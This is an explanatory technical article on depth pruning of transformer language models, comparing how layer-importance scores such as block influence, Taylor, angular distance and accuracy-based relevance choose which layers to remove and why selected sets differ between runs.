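# Which layers to prune from a language model: how layers are scored and why the chosen sets differ between runs

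## What happens when a layer is removed, and why is the choice hard?

Depth pruning shrinks a trained language model by deleting some of its layers and keeping the rest in their original order. A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Nearly all current models are transformers, which make this prediction using a stack of layers that share one design. Llama-3.1-8B, a publicly downloadable model from Meta, has 32 layers. An engineer who wants to delete 8 of them must choose which 8, and two reasonable methods can give different sets.

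### One vector, many additions

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. With h_0 for the vector that enters the first layer and h_l for the vector after layer l, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, write the rule as

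h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Here f_l stands for everything layer l computes. The layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, followed by a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Deleting layer l amounts to setting f_l to zero, and *GradMAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it the same way. The rule becomes h_l = h_(l−1), so the vector passes through unchanged. The layers of models such as Llama have identical input and output dimensions, so layer l+1 still receives a vector of the right length and the model runs without any rewiring. *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the operation straightforward for this reason. Zeroing a layer would wipe out everything the earlier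 layers had computed if each layer replaced the vector instead of adding to it.

Whether the model still runs well is another matter. Take a model with three layers. Its final vector is

h_3 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1) + f_3(h_2)

and without layer 2 it becomes

h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_3(h_1)

Removing layer 2 removes its update, f_2(h_1). Layer 3 then receives h_1 instead of the h_2 it received in training, so its update changes too. In a deep model this change reaches every later layer, so the harm from removing one layer can depend on which other layers are missing.

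Removing even one layer can do a lot of harm. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some removals had hardly any effect, but others caused sharp drops on school mathematics problems and programming tasks, while summarisation stayed largely stable.

### What deletion saves

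A deleted layer needs no computation or memory. The memory saving matters for speed because a model generates text one token at a time and has to fetch its weights from the GPU's memory for each step. *Shortened LLaMA* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) identifies this fetching, rather than arithmetic, as the main bottleneck when few requests run at once.

Su and colleagues measured about 1.3 times the original speed with 25% of the layers removed and 1.55 times with 37.5% removed. These speeds are close to the maximums of 1.33 and 1.6 that would be possible if the layers accounted for all of the running time. Other papers report similar results. *SimDiff* (2026) reports 1.17 times the speed for Llama-3.1-8B without 6 of its layers and 1.49 times without 12, and *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports 1.56 times with 37.5% removed. Removing layers also saves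 memory. When Su and colleagues removed 8 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, its weights shrank from 16.1 to 12.6 gigabytes. Removing 24 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B, their largest model, reduced it from 53.8 to 35.6 gigabytes, which allowed it to fit on one 48-gigabyte card.

Pruning can also keep every layer and either set individual weights to zero or narrow the matrices inside each layer, for instance by cutting whole neurons (*Compressing LLMs with MoP*, 2026). In *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), Hu, Wu and colleagues compared three ways of pruning Llama-3.1-8B by a nominal 50%. Text generation ran 1.14 times as fast with a regular pattern of zeroed weights, 1.70 times as fast with narrower layers and 1.91 times as fast with fewer layers, but the model with fewer layers lost the most accuracy.

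Developers use depth pruning in models they release. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral pruned a parent model of 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then to 8 billion, then to 3 billion. The three smaller models have 40, 34 and 26 layers. Mistral also narrowed the layers, and after each cut it trained the smaller model to match the parent's output probabilities.

In most models the layers are the same size, so the saving depends almost entirely on how many are removed. Qwen3.8-27B is a partial exception because only one layer in four keeps a growing store of data about earlier tokens, so the memory saved on long texts also depends on which layers are removed. The number of layers to remove is the budget, and the layers chosen are the removal set. Once the budget is fixed, the choice of removal set matters almost entirely for its effect on the model's quality.

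### Putting a number on the harm

The usual measure of quality is perplexity. One runs the model over a text of N tokens, notes the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next, and computes

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

The quantity inside the exponential is the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The removal damage of a set of layers can be defined as the rise in average loss when the model runs without them. A rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity, since exp(0.69) is about 2.

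A pruned model's perplexity is informative only when compared with the intact model's perplexity under the same conditions. Pandhare and Dhoka (2026), in *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models*, compare perplexities only within one model and one test language, because models split text into tokens differently. Even for closely related models on the same dataset, reported perplexities can differ widely. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Su and colleagues report 13.7 for the intact, instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, while Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, report 6.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. Su and colleagues tested on sequences of only 256 tokens, which leave a model little context to predict from, and that probably explains a good part of the gap.

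The objective is the quantity that selection tries to preserve, such as perplexity or accuracy on a set of exam questions. Researchers measure it on inputs called the calibration text, which they use only for scoring, not for training the model. They then test the pruned model on other text, since a set of layers chosen for removal can suit the calibration text by luck.

The amounts of calibration text are small and vary widely. Lu and colleagues computed some of their scores on 10 passages of 128 tokens from a corpus of books, 1,280 tokens in all. Su and colleagues used 16 sequences of 256 tokens, and Pandhare and Dhoka used 150 passages of about the same length. Kim, Yun and colleagues used 64 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most 131,072 tokens, which is up to about a hundred times as much text as Lu and colleagues used.

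### Ten million candidates

Kim, Yun and colleagues treat the choice as a search over sets of layers. Given the number of layers to remove, an objective and a calibration text, the goal is to find the set whose removal harms the objective least on that text. The best set therefore depends on the model, the number of layers, the objective and the text, and the best 8 layers to remove may not include the best 7.

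There are 10,518,300 ways to remove 8 layers out of 32, and comparing them all would mean running a different model for each. In one search on Llama-3.1-8B, Su and colleagues evaluated 319 pruned models in 384 seconds on a single GPU, or 1.2 seconds each, using a very short calibration text. At that pace, evaluating every set of 8 would take nearly five months, and evaluating all 225,792,840 sets of 12 would take more than eight years.

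Removing layers in groups reduces the number of possible subsets. Su and colleagues paired adjacent layers, which turns 32 layers into 16 groups and leaves 1,820 ways to remove 4 groups. They then evaluated every subset of groups up to a limited budget in four model families, about 53,000 subsets in total. This method excludes any set that removes only one layer of a pair.

Most methods try far fewer sets. One-shot selection scores every layer once in the intact model and deletes the lowest-scoring ones. The score may be the damage from removing that layer alone, or a measure that takes less compute and doesn't require removing any layers. Greedy selection deletes only the lowest-scoring layer, scores the remaining layers again in the shortened model, and repeats until it has removed the target number. If scoring a layer requires running the model without it, one-shot selection takes 32 runs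 for a 32-layer model, while greedy selection of 8 layers takes 32 + 31 + … + 25 = 228. Kim, Yun and colleagues timed both methods selecting 7 layers to remove from LLaMA3 8B. One-shot selection took 551 seconds and greedy selection took 3,223.

The extra runs allow greedy selection to account for the layers already removed, which one-shot selection does not do. But greedy selection never puts a layer back. Suppose that removing layer 20 does the least harm of any single layer, but the best pair to remove is 18 and 23. Greedy selection removes layer 20 first and can no longer reach that pair. Wider searches partly avoid this problem, for example by carrying several partial sets forward at once (beam search), but they take longer. Beam search took 13,869 seconds in the same comparison.

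### How alike are two removal sets?

The Jaccard overlap of two sets of layers is the number of layers they share divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose one run removes layers 20, 21, 22 and 23, and another removes 21, 22, 23 and 26. They share three of the five layers that appear in either set, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two sets of 8 that have half their layers in common share 4 of 12 distinct layers, so their overlap is only 0.33.

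Some overlap arises by pure chance. If two runs each picked 8 of 32 layers at random, every layer in one set would have a chance of 8/32 of being in the other. The sets would share 2 layers on average out of 14 in total, an overlap of about 0.14. Chance pairs scatter around that figure. Roughly 8% of them share four layers or more, and about 1% share five or more. The chance level also climbs with the budget:

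| Layers removed, of 32 | Average number shared by chance | Overlap at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 4.5 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.33 |

These figures assume that every layer is a candidate for removal, which is often untrue. For two of their scores, Kim and colleagues (2024) always kept the first four layers and the last two, because removing early layers had severely reduced quality. That leaves 26 candidates in a 32-layer model, and two random sets of 8 drawn from them overlap by about 0.18. With only 16 candidates, the overlap would be 0.33. Two runs can therefore overlap by well over 0.14 just because both keep the layers that every method would keep.

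The overlap also doesn't measure how well the pruned models perform. If one run removes only layer 21 and another removes only layer 22, they have zero overlap, even if the two models perform equally well.

### What can differ between two runs

When two runs on the same model with the same budget return different sets, at least six things may have differed:

- The sample drawn. Two random draws from one corpus contain different passages. Kim, Yun and colleagues worked with a single fixed random seed; Pandhare and Dhoka repeated their selection on five draws.
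- The size of the sample.
- Its domain, such as encyclopedia articles, web pages, novels or conversations, and its language.
- The objective, for instance perplexity on running text or the probability of the right answer to a multiple-choice question.
- The search: one-shot, greedy or something wider, together with any rule that protects certain layers.
- The repair, a correction that some methods fit after removal without training the model, such as a linear map in place of the missing layers. One run may score each candidate set with the repair in place and another without it.

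Published comparisons often change several factors at once. Kim, Yun and colleagues note that a new pruning method usually introduces a new score and a new search together, so readers cannot tell which one brought the improvement. They held the search fixed when they compared objectives, but they acknowledge that they changed the text along with the objective. One configuration used perplexity on web text, and the other used the margin between right and wrong answers on commonsense questions.

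## How can a layer be scored without removing it?

One-shot selection needs a score for every layer, and several scores can be computed without removing each layer in turn and rerunning the model. Those that take the least compute use only a layer's position in the stack or its stored weights. Others need a single pass of the calibration text through the intact model, during which the software records the vectors that enter and leave each layer.

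### Position

Reverse-order pruning removes layers starting from the end of the model, assuming that later layers matter less. This is plausible because deleting a layer disturbs only the layers after it, and a late layer has few of those. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that keeps the last layer. To remove n layers from a model with L layers, it deletes layers L − n to L − 1, so removing 8 of 32 means deleting layers 24 to 31 and keeping layer 32. The rule doesn't require running the full model or choosing a calibration text.

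There is good reason to exempt the last layer. In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) deleted it from Llama-2-7B, and perplexity on a sample of books rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Perplexity was 7.65 when they deleted only the layer's attention part and 12.35 when they deleted only its feed-forward part. They attribute this to the final feed-forward part effectively belonging to the classifier that turns the last vector into token probabilities.

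The rule works better if the model is fine-tuned afterwards. On Llama-2-70B, Gromov and colleagues found that deleting the deepest layers without fine-tuning quickly pushed question-answering accuracy towards chance. After a small amount of fine-tuning, the same deletion did about as well as choosing layers by their similarity. Lu and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned the models, and tested them on eight benchmarks. Removing the deepest layers gave an average score of 50.6%, the highest of the seven selection rules they tried. The intact models averaged 59.1%, and models with randomly chosen layers removed averaged 34.1%.

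### Weight magnitude and gradients

The magnitude score comes from older work on pruning individual weights. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim and colleagues extend it to layers by adding up absolute values:

M_l = Σ |w|, summed over every weight w in the matrices of layer l

A layer's magnitude score can be computed in one read through the model file. It relies on the assumption that small weights carry little information, which is doubtful for a whole layer. Each layer first normalises its input and multiplies it by learned gains. Doubling those gains and halving the weights in the matrices applied to the result leaves the layer's output unchanged but lowers its magnitude score.

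The Taylor score adds information about the loss. Suppose a weight w is set to zero. To first order, the new loss is the old loss minus w times the gradient ∂Loss/∂w, where the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. The size of the change is therefore about |w × ∂Loss/∂w|, and the layer's score is the sum:

T_l = Σ |w × ∂Loss/∂w|

Scoring layers with gradients requires a backward pass as well as a forward pass, and enough memory to store one gradient per weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gradients take up roughly another 16 gigabytes if they have the same precision as the weights.

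The Taylor approximation is reliable for small changes, but deleting a layer sets all its weights to zero at once. For example, if a single weight has loss (w − 1)² and training has left it at 1.1, the gradient is 0.2 and the Taylor score is 0.22. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss from 0.01 to 1, an increase of 0.99. Training pushes gradients towards zero, so a weight can matter a great deal and still score low.

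The early layers of LLaMA-7B looked unimportant by both scores, so Kim and colleagues protected the first four layers and the last two from pruning. The table shows results with and without this protection, after 20% of the parameters were removed and the model was lightly retrained. The original model had a perplexity of 12.6 and an accuracy of 66.3%.

| Score | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
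|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7,720.7 | 34.4% |
| Magnitude, ends protected | 19.4 | 56.1% |
| Taylor | 3,631.7 | 35.5% |
| Taylor, ends protected | 20.2 | 63.5% |

Protecting the layers at both ends is itself a position rule, and it made far more difference than the choice between the two scores. Lu and colleagues, who did not report such protection, found that magnitude averaged 36.2% across their four models, little better than random selection. The Taylor score averaged 44.2%, but its results varied widely by model. It was no better than random selection on Vicuna-7B but beat reverse order on Gemma2-2B.

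### Block influence

Men and colleagues introduced block influence, which measures how far a layer turns the residual stream. With h_(l−1) for the vector entering layer l and h_l for the vector leaving it,

BI_l = 1 − average over tokens of cos(h_(l−1), h_l)

where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The dot product a · b multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The assumption is that a layer contributes little if its output points almost the same way as its input. Every layer can be scored in one forward pass, without gradients or correct answers.

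Suppose a token enters a layer as (3, 4) and the layer adds (1, −1), so the token leaves as (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Their cosine is therefore 24/25 = 0.96, which gives a block influence of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. A real calculation uses vectors with thousands of entries and averages the result over all tokens.

If the layer adds the same update, (1, −1), to a vector ten times as long, the input (30, 40) becomes (31, 39). The cosine rises to about 0.9996, and the block influence drops to about 0.0004, a hundredth of its previous value.

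An update can look tiny by this measure and still decide the prediction. If the model picks between two tokens by the sign of the vector's second entry, a layer that turns (100, −0.5) into (100, 0.5) flips the prediction, but its block influence is only 0.00005. Normalising the vector before the output doesn't help, because dividing both entries by the same positive number doesn't change their signs. Block influence also ignores changes in length. A layer that doubles (3, 4) to (6, 8) has a block influence of zero, although it makes every later update smaller relative to the stream.

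This matters because the stream tends to grow as it passes through the layers. Men and colleagues show that in a randomly initialised model of the usual design, the stream's length grows roughly with the square root of depth, while the size of each update stays about constant. Suppose the update at layer l has length 1 and is at right angles to a stream of length √l. Block influence is then 1 − √(l/(l+1)), which is 0.11 at l = 4 and 0.02 at l = 25. The later layer scores about a fifth as high, even though its update is just as long. Late layers may therefore get low scores partly because the stream is longer there.

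That preference is strong in practice. Men and colleagues removed layers 21 to 29 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B, numbered from 0, and layers 26 to 35 of the 40 in Llama-2-13B. The layers they removed from two Baichuan models were also consecutive and near the end. Without retraining, the pruned Llama-2-7B averaged 41.2 over 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly, from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which requires writing one-sentence summaries, fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

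Men and colleagues found that block influence chose better layers than reverse order. Lu and colleagues found the opposite, with block influence averaging 42.9% against 50.6% for reverse order. The results are compatible because only Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before comparing the methods. They also used very short calibration text. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that cosine similarity often misrepresents how much a layer matters. The next section compares such scores with measured damage.

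### The angle across a whole block

Block influence scores layers one at a time, although the aim is usually to remove several. Gromov and colleagues instead compare the vector entering a run of n consecutive layers with the vector leaving it:

d(h_l, h_(l+n)) = (1/π) × arccos( (h_l · h_(l+n)) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+n)‖) )

The arccosine turns the cosine back into an angle, and dividing by π puts the result between 0 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) are about 16 degrees apart, so their distance is 0.09. Gromov and colleagues use only the last token of each passage, because only that token's vector can depend on the whole passage. They average the distance over many passages and remove the block of consecutive layers with the smallest average.

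Scoring a run of consecutive layers as a whole can give a different result from scoring each layer separately. Eight layers that each turn the vector by 16 degrees in the same direction together turn it by about 130 degrees. If the turns alternate between one direction and its opposite, the vector ends up where it started. Each layer's block influence is the same in both cases, but the distance between the run's input and output is large in the first case and zero in the second.

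The method assumes that the best layers to remove are next to each other, which rules out any set with a gap. This makes the search trivial, since a run of 8 layers can start in only 25 places in a 32-layer model, while there are about 10.5 million ways to choose any 8 layers.

Gromov and colleagues computed these distances for seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, averaging over 10,000 samples from C4, a collection of web pages. The smallest distances were usually among the deeper layers. Groups of consecutive layers that included the final layer had the largest or nearly the largest distances, which supports keeping that layer. The two Qwen models were unusual in also having small distances among some of their early layers.

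### Adding the size of the change

*SimDiff* tries to fix the blind spot for length by combining block influence with a measure of how much the layer changes its input. There are two versions of that measure:

MSSD_l = average over tokens of ‖h_l − h_(l−1)‖²

MASD_l = average over tokens and vector entries of |h_l − h_(l−1)|

Neither MSSD nor MASD divides by the length of the stream, so in the worked example MSSD is 2 and MASD is 1 whether the input is (3, 4) or (30, 40). Squaring gives extra weight to occasional large changes, so MSSD favours keeping layers that make them, while MASD favours keeping layers that make steady changes.

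The combined score, where D_l is either measure, is

I_l = α × σ(D_l) + (1 − α) × BI_l / 2, with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ maps the measure to a fixed range, and α sets its weight. However, σ gives almost the same value to two layers that both make large changes, even if one changes its input twice as much as the other. For example, σ(5) is 0.993 and σ(10) is 0.99995.

*SimDiff* computes the measures on 512 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, about a million tokens. To choose α, it repeatedly prunes the model with two different values, measures the perplexity of each pruned model on 100 WikiText-2 samples, and discards the outer third of the remaining range on the side of the worse value. Computing the layer measures requires only the intact model, but tuning α requires running pruned ones.

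With 25% of the layers removed from LLaMA2-7B and no retraining, the MSSD version kept 91.4% of the original average score, the MASD version 88.7%, and block influence 88.5%. The gap was much wider on LLaMA3.1-8B with 8 layers removed, where *SimDiff* averaged 49.0% on eight tasks and block influence 36.8%, compared with 62.8% for the intact model. The MSSD version led by only 0.3 points with 6 layers removed and by 0.1 with 12. Much of the advantage on this model therefore comes from avoiding the sharp drop in score that block influence produces when certain numbers of layers are removed.

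Switching from MSSD to MASD can matter more than switching from block influence to MSSD. With 12 layers removed from Mistral-7B-v0.3, perplexity was 1,833 under block influence, 1,131 under MSSD and 48 under MASD. But MASD's accuracy on LLaMA3.1-8B was sensitive to α, peaking between 0.6 and 0.8 and collapsing at 0.9. In a smaller experiment, *StructLens* (2026) keeps the form of block influence but replaces the cosine with similarities based on tree structures, and reports better results on Llama3.1 8B Instruct.

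### Comparing every layer with every other

Block influence compares a layer's output with its own input, and the angular distance compares the vectors at the two ends of a run of layers. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* compares the inputs of every pair of layers. It runs 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4 through the intact model and fills a table S, in which S_ij is the average cosine between the vectors entering layers i and j. For neighbouring layers, S_ij is one minus the block influence of the earlier layer.

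The average of all the pairs then gives a locality score:

locality = −log₂(average of S_ij over all pairs of different layers)

A high score means that distant layers work on quite different vectors, so any similarity is between nearby layers. Llama-3.1-8B scores 1.149, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.45. Qwen3-14B scores 0.644, or an average cosine of 0.64. The method sorts the layers into two clusters if the score is at least 1.0, three if it is between 0.7 and 1.0, and four if it is lower. It uses spectral clustering, a standard technique that groups items using the eigenvectors of a matrix derived from their similarities.

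The method removes layers in two stages. It first removes one layer from each cluster, choosing the one most similar on average to the rest of its cluster. It then repeatedly finds the cluster whose remaining layers are most alike and removes the most similar layer there, until it has removed the target number of layers. It never removes the first or last layer. Spreading removals across clusters in the first stage helps. With 7 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity on C4 was 35.4 with both stages and 56.3 with only the second.

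The chosen layers need not be consecutive. With a budget of seven layers, the method picked layers 10 and 22 to 27 in Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 in Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-8B, average perplexity over three text collections was 27.9, compared with 262.7 for block influence. The difference was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.0 against 67.2. The paper warns that two layers with similar inputs need not do the same job. It also set the thresholds for the number of clusters using the models it tested, and used Gemma-2-9B as a separate check.

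Yun and Lim (2026), in *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy*, replace this table of vector similarities with one computed from the weights. They do this because a calibration pass requires running the original model, and a GPU that can hold the pruned model may be too small for that.

Two matrices in each layer write into the residual stream, one at the end of the attention part and one at the end of the feed-forward part. Their outputs share a common space, so they can be compared across layers. Yun and Lim centre each matrix W and compute G = W Wᵀ, which describes the directions in the stream that the matrix can write to and doesn't depend on the order of the layer's internal neurons. They treat the G matrices of two layers as long lists of numbers, take the cosine between them, and average the result for the two kinds of matrix. This average makes up half of the similarity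 between two layers, and the other half comes from comparing the overall sizes of the seven weight matrices in each layer. Clustering and removal then follow almost the same procedure as locality-aware pruning.

The assumption is that layers able to write in similar directions are redundant. Weights alone can't show which of those directions a layer uses on real text. Even so, the method does surprisingly well. Across three models with two budgets each, and without retraining, it averaged 57.4% on nine tasks. Locality-aware pruning averaged 57.9%, and magnitude with the ends protected averaged 43.0%. Block influence averaged 54.4%, but much of its deficit came from a single bad result, which shows up in the figures for Llama-3.1-8B:

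| Layers removed, of 32 | Block influence | Most similar run | Locality-aware | Weight redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.2% | 59.0% | 60.1% | 59.1% |
| 7 | 57.1% | 42.6% | 57.2% | not tested |
| 8 | 42.1% | 42.1% | 54.3% | 53.8% |
| 9 | 41.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% | not tested |

The figures for 6 and 8 layers come from Yun and Lim. The figures for 7 and 9 come from the locality-aware paper, which shares some authors with theirs and uses the same nine tasks. The unpruned model scores about 67.7%. The column for the most similar run shows LLM-Streamline, which, like the method of Gromov and colleagues, removes one run of consecutive layers whose input and output are similar.

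With 6 layers removed, the four methods score within about a point of each other, but block influence loses 15 points between 7 and 8 layers. *SimDiff*, from a different group, reports a similar fall for block influence on the same model, from 52.8% with 6 layers removed to 36.8% with 8. Removing the most similar run of 7 layers hurt the model more than removing the most similar run of 9. This can happen because the method chooses a new run for each budget, and the longer run need not contain the shorter one. A comparison at a single budget can therefore make a method look much better or worse than it generally is. On Mistral-Nemo-12B with 10 of 40 layers removed, all four methods scored between 56.6% and 57.2%.

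### Which scores can change between runs?

Scoring layers by position, magnitude or weight redundancy requires no text and gives the same selection every time for a given model and budget. The clustering step in weight redundancy starts from random values, so Yun and Lim fix the random seed to keep the result stable.

The Taylor score, block influence, angular distance, *SimDiff* and locality-aware pruning all average over a calibration text, so a new sample changes their values slightly. Whether this changes which layers are removed depends on how close the scores are near the cut-off. Suppose the eight lowest-scoring layers are removed, and the eighth scores 0.040 while the ninth scores 0.041. If scores typically move by 0.002 between samples, these two layers will often swap places, but a layer that scores 0.300 will always be kept. *SimDiff* can also vary because the sample used to tune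 α can shift the balance between its two terms.

Published checks differ on whether the choice of layers depends on the text used for scoring. Locality-aware pruning selected 7 layers in Llama-3.1-8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B, and each model's set stayed the same in every test, with 32 to 512 passages of 512 to 2,048 tokens from C4 or WikiText-2. Lu and colleagues found the Taylor score less stable on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It chose one set of 8 layers with 1, 5 or 10 passages and a different set with 30 or 50, so agreement among the smaller samples did not show that the choice had settled. After fine-tuning, average accuracy was about 36% with the first set and about 55% with the second.

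A scoring method that gives the same result on every run can still choose the wrong layers. Scoring by weight magnitude, with no layers protected from removal, selects the same layers of LLaMA-7B each time, and removing them raises the model's perplexity from 12.6 to 7,720.7.

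## Does measuring the damage directly give a different answer?

All the scores so far estimate a layer's importance from its position, its weights or the vectors around it. The direct approach is to remove each layer in turn, run the model on the calibration text, measure the loss of quality and put the layer back. When removing only one layer, this finds the best choice on that text by definition. When removing several, it is also an estimate, because the loss from removing them together need not equal the sum of their separate losses. The result also depends on how quality is measured.

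### Perplexity, divergence and accuracy

The perplexity score in Kim and colleagues' *Shortened LLaMA* is the perplexity of the model with one layer deleted. The intact model's loss is the same for every layer, so this score ranks layers in the same order as removal damage does.

On LLaMA-7B, several layers could be removed with only a slight rise in perplexity, but removing the first or last layers raised it much more, so this score doesn't need a rule to protect the ends of the model, unlike magnitude and Taylor. Kim and colleagues found that selecting layers by perplexity gave lower perplexity than Taylor with protected ends, but no better accuracy. After they removed 20% of the parameters and lightly retrained the model, perplexity was 17.7 against 20.2 for Taylor, and accuracy was 61.9% against 63.5%. With 35% removed, perplexity was 23.1 against 33.2, and the accuracies were within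 0.2 points of each other.

Perplexity depends only on the probability of the one token that came next. A divergence compares the whole output distribution of the shortened model with that of the full model. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) × log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

The measure is zero when the full model (P) and the shortened model (Q) agree exactly. It can be computed without a set of correct answers because it compares the shortened model with the full one.

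In *Efficient Hybrid Language Model Compression through Group-Aware SSM Pruning*, Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) scored the 52 layers of NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 8B by this divergence, averaged over 256 samples. Each layer of that model holds a single component: attention, a feed-forward network, or Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention. The most important layers were at the start and end. The first attention layer was among the least important, although the other attention layers mattered more than their neighbours. The team then removed between 4 and 26 of the lowest-scoring layers and retrained on 126 billion tokens. Scores on tests of core knowledge barely fell, but mathematics and coding became much worse, even though the removed layers had the lowest average divergence.

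NVIDIA has also used squared error in place of a divergence. For the 56-billion-parameter version, *Nemotron-H* (2025) compares the vectors just before the output head, and layer 84, one of the model's ten attention layers, ranked among the least important. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) instead compares the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and uses the error for greedy selection. However, adding 5 to every logit produces a squared error of 25 without changing any probability.

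Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, argue for measuring accuracy itself. With A for the full model's accuracy on a task, A_(−l) for its accuracy without layer l, and r for the accuracy of random guessing, their score is

relevance_l = 1 − max(A_(−l) − r, 0) / max(A − r, 0)

On a test with four options per question, r is 25%. If a model scores 75% and removing a layer lowers its accuracy to 50%, the layer's relevance is 1 − 25/50 = 0.5. The relevance is 1 if accuracy falls to chance or below, and 0 if accuracy doesn't change. If accuracy rises to 80%, the relevance is −0.1, so a negative score means the model does better without the layer. The score is meaningless if the full model doesn't beat chance on the task.

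The three measures can disagree about the same deletion. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and A is the right one:

| Model | A | B | C | Rise in loss | Divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | | | A |
| Without layer X | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.42 | A |
| Without layer Y | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.007 | B |

Deleting layer X shifts probability among the wrong tokens, which changes the divergence but not perplexity or accuracy. Deleting layer Y barely changes the distribution but turns a right answer into a wrong one. X is therefore the better layer to remove by perplexity or accuracy, while Y is better by divergence.

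### A proof that cosine can fail

Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that removing the layer with the lowest block influence, which they call the cosine-similarity score, can make every answer wrong. For any calibration set of distinct inputs with known answers, and any small positive number ε, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly but answers every input wrongly when one particular intermediate layer is removed. That layer's score is exactly ε, lower than every other layer's.

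A simplified version of their construction needs only three layers and a vector with three entries. A classifier reads the first two entries of the final vector, and the right answer is always the class of the first entry. With 1 and 100 for the two free constants in the proof, the vector develops like this:

| Step | Vector afterwards | Block influence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0, 1, 0) | |
| Layer 1 adds 100 to the third entry | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
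| Layer 2 adds 1 to the first entry | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to itself and takes 100 off the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

With layer 2, the first entry ends at 101 and the second at 1. Without layer 2, the first entry is still 0 when it reaches layer 3, and 100 times 0 is 0. The final vector is then (0, 1, 0), so the classifier picks the wrong class.

This works for two reasons. First, layer 3 amplifies a small change, turning a difference of 1 into a difference of 101. Hinostroza and colleagues call this a snowball effect. Second, layers 1 and 3 make large changes to the third entry, which the classifier doesn't use. Those changes raise the scores of layers 1 and 3, and the 100 in the third entry makes layer 2's update look negligible by comparison. The large entry can be spread over many moderate ones, so the argument doesn't depend on a single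 extreme value.

The theorem rules out any guarantee that a layer with low block influence is safe to remove, but it doesn't estimate how often such a layer is unsafe to remove. The construction for arbitrary data is highly artificial, because each input is a single token whose embedding already encodes the right answer, so the model could solve the task with no layers at all. A trained model could contain both ingredients in a weak form and still have cosine scores that work well enough, and measurements are needed to find out whether it does.

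### Tests on Pythia, Mistral and OLMo

Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three open 32-layer models (Pythia, Mistral and OLMo) and compared each layer's cosine score with the change in accuracy. They used ten datasets: web pages, two collections of instructions and code, a set of mathematics problems, and six tests of reading, science and common sense. They excluded the first two and last two layers of each model from the comparison.

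The correlation between cosine score and accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. The sign is negative because a higher score should go with a larger fall in accuracy. Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line fit on the cosine scores would account for 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in accuracy.

They then ranked the 28 remaining layers by each measure, for each model and dataset. The cosine rank was wrong in 93.8% of cases and seriously wrong in 53.6%. The 93.8% is weaker evidence against cosine than it seems, because it includes one-place errors, such as cosine putting a layer fifth when accuracy puts it fourth. A random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, more than five places out in about 65%, and more than ten places out in 39%. Whether 53.6% is much better than guessing therefore depends on how many places out counts as a serious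 error.

Comparing exact ranks is also too strict when many layers can each be removed with little harm. If removing any one of six layers changes accuracy by less than half a point, their order in the accuracy ranking is partly due to chance, and pruning one instead of another would hardly affect the resulting model.

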